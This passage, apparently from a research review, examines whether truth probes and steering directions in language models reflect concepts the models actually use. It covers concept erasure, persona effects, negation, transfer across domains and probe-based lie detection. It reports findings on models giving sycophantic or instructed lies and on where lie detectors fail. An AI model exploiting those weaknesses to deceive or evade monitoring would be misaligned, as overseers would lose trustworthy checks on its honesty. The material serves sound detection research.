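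| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad part of speech** | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| **Named entities** | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| **Start of a phrase** | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| **Grammatical relations** | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The start of a phrase is the clearest case of a property that a probe can decode but BERT apparently doesn't use. The probe was 85% accurate, while always guessing the more common answer would be right only 59% of the time. Yet removing the property did not harm BERT's predictions. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09, though six cases are too few to estimate it well.

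Two details limit the conclusion about phrases. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, removing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end reduced it by 1.5. They also suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them in the last one. Removing the information at the last layer would not reveal that earlier use, because it affects only what the model does afterward.

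The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, even though the effect was large. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs information about these relations. But to remove it, they removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, which destroys almost all other information too. Removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

Removing a property can also remove information that merely correlates with it. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the property they had removed and retrained the final step that predicts words. For broad part of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%. The extra labels and training raised accuracy by three or four points even when nothing had been removed, so 97.3% is close to a full recovery. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the projection had also removed other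 useful information. This test is similar to the recovery test of Zou and colleagues but less direct, because the retrained final step may use the labels in a way that the original model never did.

### Playing a scholar in 1500

The distinction between decoding a concept and using it also matters for truth. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) tested it by having language models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. In this role, the models rated 41% to 89% of false beliefs from that era as true, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the readings of truth probes also moved towards "true".

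If the truth directions had produced these answers, removing the directions should have brought the models back towards their normal answers, but it reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a model normally called 5% of the false beliefs true and the persona raised that to 65%, a 13% reduction would still leave it at about 57%. The readings of a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Ghosh reports similar results when the models wrote full sentences and with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning.

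Ghosh reported the experiment in a single-author forum post, so its exact numbers deserve less weight than its design. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect occurs across these model families but less certain about its mechanism. The experiment tested only linear probes.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, offer a partial check. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model historical personas such as Darwin, who would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scaled truth readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, Llama adopted the persona's identity in 98% of checks, but its readings for falsehoods that the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05. The personas affected readings selectively, leaving them higher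 for falsehoods the persona would have believed than for those it would have rejected.

The two experiments seem to give different results on how far truth readings follow a persona. Both show that a model can change most of its answers without a matching change along the truth direction being the cause.

Neither result shows that models ignore their representations of truth when they answer as themselves. A model playing a scholar has to work out what the scholar would say, and the truth may not help much with that. Marks and Tegmark's copying experiment did shift true-or-false answers about ordinary statements, although they copied whole activations rather than just a truth direction. Ghosh's result is more worrying for lie detection, because if a model repeats a false belief while the probe's reading moves towards "true", a detector built on that probe might classify the falsehood as sincere.

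### What can go wrong with an intervention

Steering can push an activation outside the range that the model normally produces. Suppose a researcher steers the average false statement in the two-dimensional example with α = 3, which moves it from (−1, −2) to (5, 10). Its first entry is now four standard deviations above the average for true statements, a value that only about one true statement in 30,000 would exceed. If the output changes, the researcher has learned how the model reacts to a very unusual activation, which may differ from how it handles ordinary true statements.

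Projection can cause the same problem, because a reading of zero isn't necessarily neutral. If real applicants' readings range from 1 to 4, setting them all to zero makes every applicant look less qualified than any real one. LEACE avoids this by moving readings to their average. Comparing the result with a random change of the same size also helps, because a change can reduce accuracy even if it doesn't target a concept. When Elazar and colleagues removed 585 random directions from BERT, its accuracy fell from 94% to 56%.

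Researchers also steer models to locate concepts. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this can be misleading. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, small units that each move information between tokens independently. Following an earlier experiment, they trained a probe on each head and chose the 16 whose activations best separated truthful answers from false ones. Steering these heads with differences of means made the model's answers to TruthfulQA more truthful while keeping them informative. Steering 16 random heads the same way often had no noticeable effect.

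Wang and Veitch's next experiment weakens this seemingly strong evidence that the 16 chosen heads hold the model's concept of truthfulness. They replaced the differences of means with edits that they optimised directly to make truthful answers more likely. The optimised edits to the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model to be truthful, but optimised edits to the same random heads that had failed before often did too. Editing just one head worked as well as full fine-tuning for five of 24 heads picked at random, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

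An edit at one place can apparently supply what later layers need to produce truthful answers, even if that place doesn't normally supply it. Plain steering still worked better at the heads the probes had chosen. Wang and Veitch suggest that this may be because the choice of heads and the steering directions both came from the same activations. Where the probe does badly, the difference of means may be mostly noise and so steer badly too. Their evidence covers one small model and one dataset, but a single counterexample is enough to show that successful steering doesn't prove localisation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly found that the layers where tracing methods located a fact didn't predict where editing it would succeed.

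The result of steering also depends on which output the researcher measures. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models on questionnaires about their attitude to risk and on tasks that involved taking risks. They compared nine ways of finding a direction, and found that the directions that changed the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that changed their behaviour. A researcher who used only the questionnaires could therefore find a direction that passes the manipulation test for "risk-taking" but has little effect on the risks the model takes.

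Removal tests have the opposite weakness, because a concept may survive in a form that the method doesn't remove. Suppose every man has a reading of 0 along some direction, while half the women have a reading of −1 and half have +1. The averages are equal, so LEACE wouldn't change the activations, but squaring the reading separates men from women perfectly. The neural network that recovered gender from 85% of the edited GloVe vectors must have relied on patterns that linear classifiers couldn't use. A language model's later layers aren't linear either, so they might also use such patterns.

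A linear reading can remain informative after LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if every man has a reading of 0, a quarter of women have −3 and the rest have +1, both averages are 0. But a random woman has a higher reading than a random man 75% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75. Erasure that succeeds across a whole dataset can also fail within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may still be detectable among the nurses, for example, so they sometimes train each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

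A concept removed from one activation can also remain elsewhere in the model. If a researcher removes gender only from the activation at the last token, an attention step in a later layer can copy it back from the applicant's name. Partly for this reason, *LEACE* proposes "concept scrubbing", which applies its erasure method at every layer in turn.

If removing a concept has no effect, the model may not have been using it, or it may have been using what the removal left behind. Either could explain Ghosh's result. Training a non-linear probe on the edited activations can help distinguish between these explanations. If the probe does no better than chance, it is less likely that the concept survived there. If it recovers the concept as easily as the small network recovered gender from GloVe, the removal test has not yet shown that the model can do without the concept.

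## Do language models represent truth in one way or in many?

A truth probe is most useful for statements that nobody has checked, so researchers have to train it on other statements. This works only if the model represents truth in much the same way for both sets. Researchers test this by measuring transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another, but their results have supported nearly opposite conclusions.

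### The early case for one direction

Marks and Tegmark provided much of the early evidence for a single truth direction. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two topics have little in common except that both include true and false statements. Probes also transferred better in these models than in the 7-billion-parameter version, which led Marks and Tegmark to suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts.

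They then tested whether the directions affected the model's answers. They had the model label statements about Spanish words as "TRUE" or "FALSE", and added a truth direction to its activations for the false ones. If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE", then

effect = (D for steered false statements − D for false statements)/(D for true statements − D for false statements)

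An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.42 for steered false ones, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. A difference-of-means direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations had this effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression on the same statements gave a direction with an effect of only 0.33, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

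A comparison in the same experiment weakens this evidence. Marks and Tegmark also fitted a direction to text that made no factual claims and differed only in whether the last word was likely or unlikely. Steering along this direction had an effect of 0.70. True statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text than false ones (a correlation of 0.95), so steering on these statements can hardly distinguish a truth direction from a probability direction. Classification separates the two better. On some datasets where the true statements were improbable, probes trained on probability did worse than chance, while truth probes often worked.

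### The gap on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues argued for a consistent internal concept of truthfulness using TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. The model had to choose the one correct answer from several options, and they scored its choice in three ways. Standard scoring takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as text. Under the rating method, the model describes how truthful each option is, using one of seven expressions worth from −1 to 1, and the score is the average value weighted by the probability of each expression. The last method takes the option whose activation gives the highest reading along a truthfulness direction. They fitted that direction to three different sets of examples, which gives a range:

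| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Standard scoring | Rating | Activation readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 billion parameters** | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| **13 billion** | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| **70 billion** | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| **Average** | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

They concluded that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that conflict with its internal concept of truth. The results don't support a conclusion that strong. Standard scoring measures which option is most probable as text, without requiring the model to assert anything, and many of the wrong options are misconceptions that people often write down. I can predict that someone will say cracking your knuckles causes arthritis without believing it myself or lying.

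In the larger models, asking the model for a rating closes most of the gap between standard scoring and the best readings of its activations. It recovers 29 of the 40 points in the 70-billion-parameter model and 14 of 18 in the 13-billion-parameter model. For one set of examples, the 13-billion-parameter model's ratings were slightly more accurate than the readings. Only the smallest model had activations far more informative than its ratings, possibly because it was bad at rating.

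Part of the remaining gap may also exist because Zou and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the layer and sign for the readings, which gave them an advantage over the ratings. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also cites earlier research in which probes disagreed with models' outputs, often because the probes were better calibrated when the model was uncertain. So the TruthfulQA results show that activations contain information about correctness that standard scoring misses. But to show that a model withholds knowledge, researchers would need cases where it answers a plain question by asserting something it represents as false.

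### Trouble with "not"

The case for a general truth direction ran into trouble with the simplest change to a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small neural network trained on statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They used a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters and read three of its last nine layers. On topics left out of its training, the probe was 69% to 97% accurate. Then they inserted negations, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun":

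| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scientific facts** | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| **Companies** | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. If the probe for scientific facts had ignored "not", it would have got most answers backwards and scored about 18%. Its actual score was between the two, which suggests that negation changed the probe's output, but not by enough. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the original version of every test statement to the training data, along with about 550 negations from the other topic. The probe still did only a little better than guessing.

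Contrast-consistent search was even less successful. It looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. The probes satisfied this rule almost perfectly, with losses of 0.013 or less, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average probability of truth was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not". Burns and colleagues had included a normalisation step to prevent this, but it failed here.

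Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that more labelled data would fix the underlying problem. Adding negations can rule out a probe that detects "true and contains no negation". Ruling out "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" is much harder, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they can establish. Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against treating a probe's output as the model's belief. If your uncle's stock tips were always wrong, you could make excellent forecasts by reversing them, but he would not believe your forecasts. A probe can likewise reverse or recombine whatever it finds in the activations.

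### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for the failures on negated statements. They approximate each activation as

a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the average activation for the dataset. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both cases. The vector t_P is sensitive to polarity. It points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but towards the false ones when they are negated.

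The formula shows what a probe trained only on affirmative statements will do. The difference of means for affirmative statements is 2(t_G + t_P), and for negated ones it is 2(t_G − t_P). If we use the affirmative direction to read negated statements, the average reading for true ones exceeds the average for false ones by

2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works on negated statements, though with a smaller gap between true and false ones. If the two vectors are equally long, it can't separate them, and if t_P is longer, it labels true ones false and false ones true.

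The two-dimensional example from earlier illustrates the last case. Let t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), with μ at zero. The average true and false affirmative statements are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), as before, and their negated counterparts are (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The difference-of-means direction from the affirmative statements is (2, 4), along which true negated statements score −6 and false ones score 6. If the researcher trains on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the average true statement becomes (1, 0) and the average false one (−1, 0), because the polarity-sensitive part cancels and leaves the general direction.

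Marks and Tegmark had already found that adding negations to the training data improved transfer, and they suggested that the interfering feature might be how closely the names in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not a sentence contains "not", so close association correlates with truth in affirmative statements about cities and with falsehood in negated ones, as t_P does.

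Bürger and colleagues tested their account on four models. In Llama-3-8B, two components explained more than 60% of the truth-related variation in activations, and adding statements joined by "and" or "or" didn't reveal a third important one. A detector built on the general direction was 94% accurate on topics left out of training, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements. On "and" and "or" statements, it was only 75% accurate, compared with 70% for logistic regression. Even after they removed both directions, a new probe could separate true statements about cities from false ones, so the two directions don't capture everything a probe might use. They took this as a sign that some features track truth within a single topic.

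### The answer changes with the layer

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer of each model, and Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues used, each direction explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one.

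By the formula above, a probe trained on affirmative statements should get negations backwards in early layers, fail to separate true negations from false ones around layer 12, and succeed in later layers. The results roughly matched this prediction. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions at layers 4 to 10, then transferred well from the middle layers onwards. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for statements and their negations started out opposite, became perpendicular and finally aligned. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

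This explains much of the trouble with negation, but probably not Levinstein and Herrmann's results. They probed late layers, where the general direction should have dominated. Their results could be due to their statements, which were more varied and sometimes ambiguous, or to their neural-network probes, which were better able to learn quirks of the training topics.

### Harder statements and different instructions

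Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take more work to check than a negated fact. One dataset had statements about how many of two cities were in a given country. Another used five cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by the list. A probe trained on the two-city statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city ones, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements themselves. Probes trained on sums with one operation also got worse with two operations and worse again with three. Training on two operations didn't help much, and the AUROC on three was still below 0.65.

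One possible reason is that the model hadn't worked out the answer. A model with 8 billion parameters may not be able to check that (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 while reading it, in which case no probe could find the result. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare their readings with the model's own answers, so they can't rule this out for the hardest sums. It can't fully explain the results for the five-city statements, because the AUROC of 0.82 shows that the activations contained information about the answer. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the probes.

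The truth direction that researchers find can also depend on the instructions in the prompt. In most of these studies, the model reads a statement with no indication that its truth matters. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the directions they found with and without the question were almost perpendicular, and probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers on prompts that included it.

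The question also made the model's representations of different kinds of truth more alike. Without it, probes trained on two-operation sums transferred poorly to facts about cities. When both the training and test prompts included such a question, their average AUROC was 0.96. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because the model has not evaluated the statements, rather than because it represents their truth in different ways.

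### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides of the dispute are right. On their account, a model contains some directions that track truth in almost every domain, some that track it in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with five kinds of truth:

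| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| **Definitional** | A triangle has three sides |
| **Empirical** | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| **Logical** | If a = b and b = c, then a = c |
| **Fictional** | Peter Pan can fly |
| **Ethical** | Telling a jury the correct information is acceptable |

Probes trained on any one of these types of truth transferred well to the others. For example, probes trained on definitional truth reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. Fictional examples such as "Peter Pan can fly" are literally false, so whatever these probes detect includes correctness within a story.

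Probes failed to transfer to two kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, the researchers had the model answer science questions, then asked again with a short biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who believed a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUROC of about 0.55.

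But instead of lying, the model may have changed its mind, as a student might after hearing from a physics professor. It switched less often when it had been confident or correct at first, as we would expect if it was treating the expert's opinion as evidence. If so, a truth probe that classifies the new answer as true is working properly, and the label is wrong.

The other failure has a similar complication. The researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, then gave it true and false statements to assert. They counted the true statements as lies because the user now expected falsehoods. On this dataset, a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and a perfect detector of whether the model was doing what the user expected would have one of 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they detected neither reliably.

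Ying and colleagues found that one probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone. They take this as evidence of a domain-general truth direction. However, the direction works both for ordinary facts and for the dataset where truths count as lies, so it must depend on what the user has asked for as well as on literal truth. That makes it closer to a direction for honesty or compliance.

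### Measuring whether two directions agree

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. In these experiments it was a poor guide to transfer. Ying and colleagues replaced it with a version that takes account of how much activations vary, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B)/√[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

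Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data.

For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. If the two entries of the representation vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.0001, the new measure gives (1 − 0.0009)/(1 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.998. The probes differ only in their weight on the second entry, which barely varies, so they rank statements almost identically.

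Across pairs of datasets, the new measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This is less surprising given that the measure is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, and a probe transfers to a new domain to the extent that it agrees with a probe trained there. Researchers can't use the measure to anticipate poor transfer to an unfamiliar domain, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from that domain.

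It does correct an error in earlier arguments, though. Several researchers had taken nearly perpendicular probe directions as evidence that models represent different kinds of truth separately. But noise can make directions look perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, most of which vary little. The same caution applies to the directions that Poulis and colleagues compared with and without a question, although there the drop in transfer is separate evidence of a difference.

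Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. In two Llama base models, probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74. The AUROC fell to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this drop may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether the change in activations causes the change in behaviour. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

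### Directions that detect and directions that steer

To find both general and domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues first applied iterative nullspace projection to all the domains together, which gave them five general directions. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on single domains using what was left. These probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the rest.

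These domain-specific directions might represent style rather than truth. A language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that its true and false statements may differ in style in a way particular to each domain. Their steering experiment is some evidence against this, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that captured only style would help a model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

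They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in

ln P(correct answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, which multiplied the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which multiplied the ratio by about 0.93. Even when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, the factors were only about 1.11 and 0.90. These effects are far too small to correct many wrong answers.

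The comparison also gives the domain-specific directions an advantage, because most of them came from factual datasets and the test consisted of factual questions, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The experiment therefore shows that directions from factual domains are better for steering factual answers, but not that specific directions always steer better.

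### Labels that remove shortcuts

If quirks of the training data are the main obstacle to transfer, then removing them should help. Bhandari and colleagues tried this with the labelling described earlier, in which the probe predicts whether an added "True" or "False" is right. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The label is

z = c if the added word is "True"

z = 1 − c if the added word is "False"

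They balance the four combinations so that

P(z = 1 | question and answer) = 0.5

P(z = 1 | added word) = 0.5

Suppose 80% of correct answers are short and 80% of wrong ones are long. With ordinary labels, a probe can score 80% by detecting short answers. With the new labels, half of the short answers are labelled 1 and half are labelled 0, so length alone does not help predict the label.

The researchers trained neural-network probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested them without retraining on two other sets, HaluEval and PopQA. The table compares their AUROCs with those of similar probes trained on ordinary labels of correct or incorrect:

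| Model | Test questions | New labels | Ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2b** | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On new questions, the AUROC with the new labels ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 and was higher than with ordinary labels in five of six cases. In Gemma and Llama, ordinary labels worked better on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere, as we would expect if those probes had relied on quirks of TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens (the added word or the end of the answer), so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

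Bhandari and colleagues also acknowledge a loophole. A neural-network probe could use the rule "short and True, or long and False" and score 80% in the example above, as it could with ordinary labels. A linear probe can't combine the two cues itself, so length helps it only if the model has already combined them.

The linear probes therefore give the cleanest evidence in the study. Discriminant analysis had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.70 on the new questions, all better than chance. These small models seem to have a weak signal of correctness that carries over between datasets. A detector with an AUROC of 0.6 ranks a wrong answer above a correct one 40% of the time.

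### Why do probes fail to transfer?

Bhandari and colleagues give three possible explanations for poor transfer. The labels may be confounded with other features of the data, a single direction may be too simple to capture correctness, or the model may have no common signal for a probe to find.

Confounding is the best-supported explanation, because it accounts for the probe that detected "not", the close association between cities and countries, and the improvement from more varied training data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether probes detect factual awareness or overfit their datasets. According to Ying and colleagues, the study found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

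The evidence for non-linear structure is weaker. Neural-network probes did better than linear ones in five of Bhandari and colleagues' six transfer tests, but the loophole in their labels might account for this. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were also neural networks, and they still failed on negated statements. A more complex probe has more ways to pick up shortcuts as well as correctness.

Another result from Bhandari and colleagues suggests that one direction is not enough. They trained probes on Gemma-2-2b using only the directions in which its activations varied most. With 64 of its 2,304 dimensions, a probe kept 95% of its above-chance performance on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA, which asks about more obscure people and things. With 16 dimensions, performance on PopQA was no better than chance. Testing only on more familiar questions, like those in HaluEval, would have suggested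 that a few dozen dimensions were enough.

The all-domain probe does not rule out the third explanation, that models lack a common signal, because such a probe could exist even if the model represented truth separately in every domain. Suppose one entry of the activation tracks truth about geography and another tracks truth about chemistry. Within its own subject, each entry's average differs by 4 between true and false statements. The entries vary independently, each with a variance of 1 within any group of true or false statements on one subject. A probe for geography alone has an AUROC of Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998. Adding the two entries gives a single direction that works for both subjects, with an AUROC of Φ(4/√4) ≈ 0.98, even though the subjects share no truth signal. With ten subjects the AUROC would drop to about 0.81, but wider gaps between true and false statements could keep it high.

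Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones, which would explain why it detects truth but steers the model poorly. Testing the probe on a domain left out of its training can distinguish a shared direction from a sum. Transfer from numbers to Spanish words, or from definitions to fiction, is therefore better evidence for a common signal than the probe trained on all domains. This transfer makes it unlikely that models represent every kind of truth separately. If the labels in the sycophancy results are right, it is equally unlikely that one direction learned from plain facts will work everywhere.

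### An argument from Tarski

These findings leave open the possibility that a better probe, trained on better data, would classify every statement correctly. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that this is impossible in principle. He adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which states that no sufficiently expressive language can fully define truth for its own sentences.

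Suppose a probe gives every sentence a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. English can describe the probe, so it contains this sentence, which we can call L:

"The probe's verdict on this sentence is FALSE."

If the probe's verdict on L is TRUE, then L misreports the verdict, so L is false and the probe is wrong. If the verdict is FALSE, then L reports it accurately, so L is true and the probe is wrong again. No other verdict is available, so the probe must misclassify at least one sentence.

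Jansma tried this on Qwen3.5-4B with a simple probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and its only mistakes were about arithmetic. Its scores on sentences like L were scattered, with no apparent pattern. Self-reference alone wasn't the problem, since the probe scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately.

An obvious reply is to let truth come in degrees between 0 and 1. Take the classic liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If its degree of truth is x, then the sentence claims something that is true to degree 1 − x, so we need

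x = 1 − x

which gives x = 0.5. More generally, whenever a sentence's degree of truth depends on its own score through a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, there is at least one consistent score.

But the reply fails for sentences that set a sharp threshold for a truth score, such as "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5". No score is consistent, because a score below 0.5 would make the sentence true, so it should score 1, and a score of 0.5 or more would make it false, so it should score 0. We can avoid the problem by banning such sentences, but then the probe no longer covers everything English can express.

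The argument validly rules out any method that is right about every sentence in a language that can describe the method itself. It doesn't depend on activations or on the probe being linear, so its conclusion has little to do with directions. It applies equally to a neural-network probe, a second language model that checks the first, and a human fact-checker who has to publish a verdict of true or false on every sentence.

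Anyone can tell whether L is true by checking how the probe classified it. A second probe could classify L correctly, but it would misclassify another sentence about itself. The argument doesn't apply to a probe that doesn't classify sentences about itself, but such a probe doesn't cover every sentence.

A probe could therefore be right about every city, chemical element and company in the datasets above without contradicting the theorem. The failures researchers have found need other explanations, because they involve sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which are not about a probe.

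## Can internal readings tell a lie from a mistake?

Even a probe that correctly classified every factual statement as true or false could not tell a lie from a mistake. Suppose a screening model tells a rejected applicant that the job requires a driving licence when it doesn't. The probe would flag the statement as false whether the model had misread the job description or invented the requirement to justify the rejection. A lie detector has to distinguish these two cases, so building one requires evidence of what the model believes.

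### What would count as a belief?

One way to find out what people believe is to pay them for forecasts. Suppose someone who announces a probability x for an event gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If they really think the probability is p, they expect to earn

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

which is highest when x = p. With p = 0.7, announcing 0.7 earns 79 cents on average, while announcing certainty earns 70.

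This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking for an internal representation that plays the role of a belief. They set four conditions, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Condition | What it requires | A case that fails |
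|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Readings are mostly right on settled facts that the model should know | The contrast-consistent probes that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, but were right only 50% to 57% of the time |
| **Coherence** | Readings respect logic and survive rewording | Azaria and Mitchell's probe, which did well on plain statements and badly on negated ones |
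| **Uniformity** | The same way of reading works across subjects | A model that stores truth along one direction for geography and reverses it for chemistry |
| **Use** | The model draws on the representation when it produces its output | The truth directions in Ghosh's experiment, whose removal undid at most 13% of a persona's effect on the answers |

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use by imagining a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, the model was probably relying on that representation. The test is harder to apply to a model that may be lying, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but use them to produce different answers.

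Some critics object that a system trained only to predict text can't believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that tracking the truth may help a model predict text well, just as humans came to track some truths through evolution, which selected for reproduction. They leave open whether any model has a representation that meets their conditions.

Researchers can check the accuracy condition only on settled facts that the model should know. Passing therefore doesn't show that a reading will match what the model believes when the model is mistaken, which matters for lie detection. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with true beliefs and extending the method to false ones once it is reliable.

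### Detectors trained on instructed lies

Zou and colleagues built their honesty detector from the contrasting instructions described earlier, which told the model to be honest or untruthful. The resulting direction distinguished the two instructions on held-out examples more than 90% of the time. For the detector, they added up readings from several layers at each token. The detector responded to lies the model had not been told to tell, but also when the model merely discussed lying.

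The training data may explain the false alarms. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the statements were all true scientific facts, even in the "untruthful" condition. The direction could therefore represent anything the model associates with an instruction to deceive, including the topic of deception.

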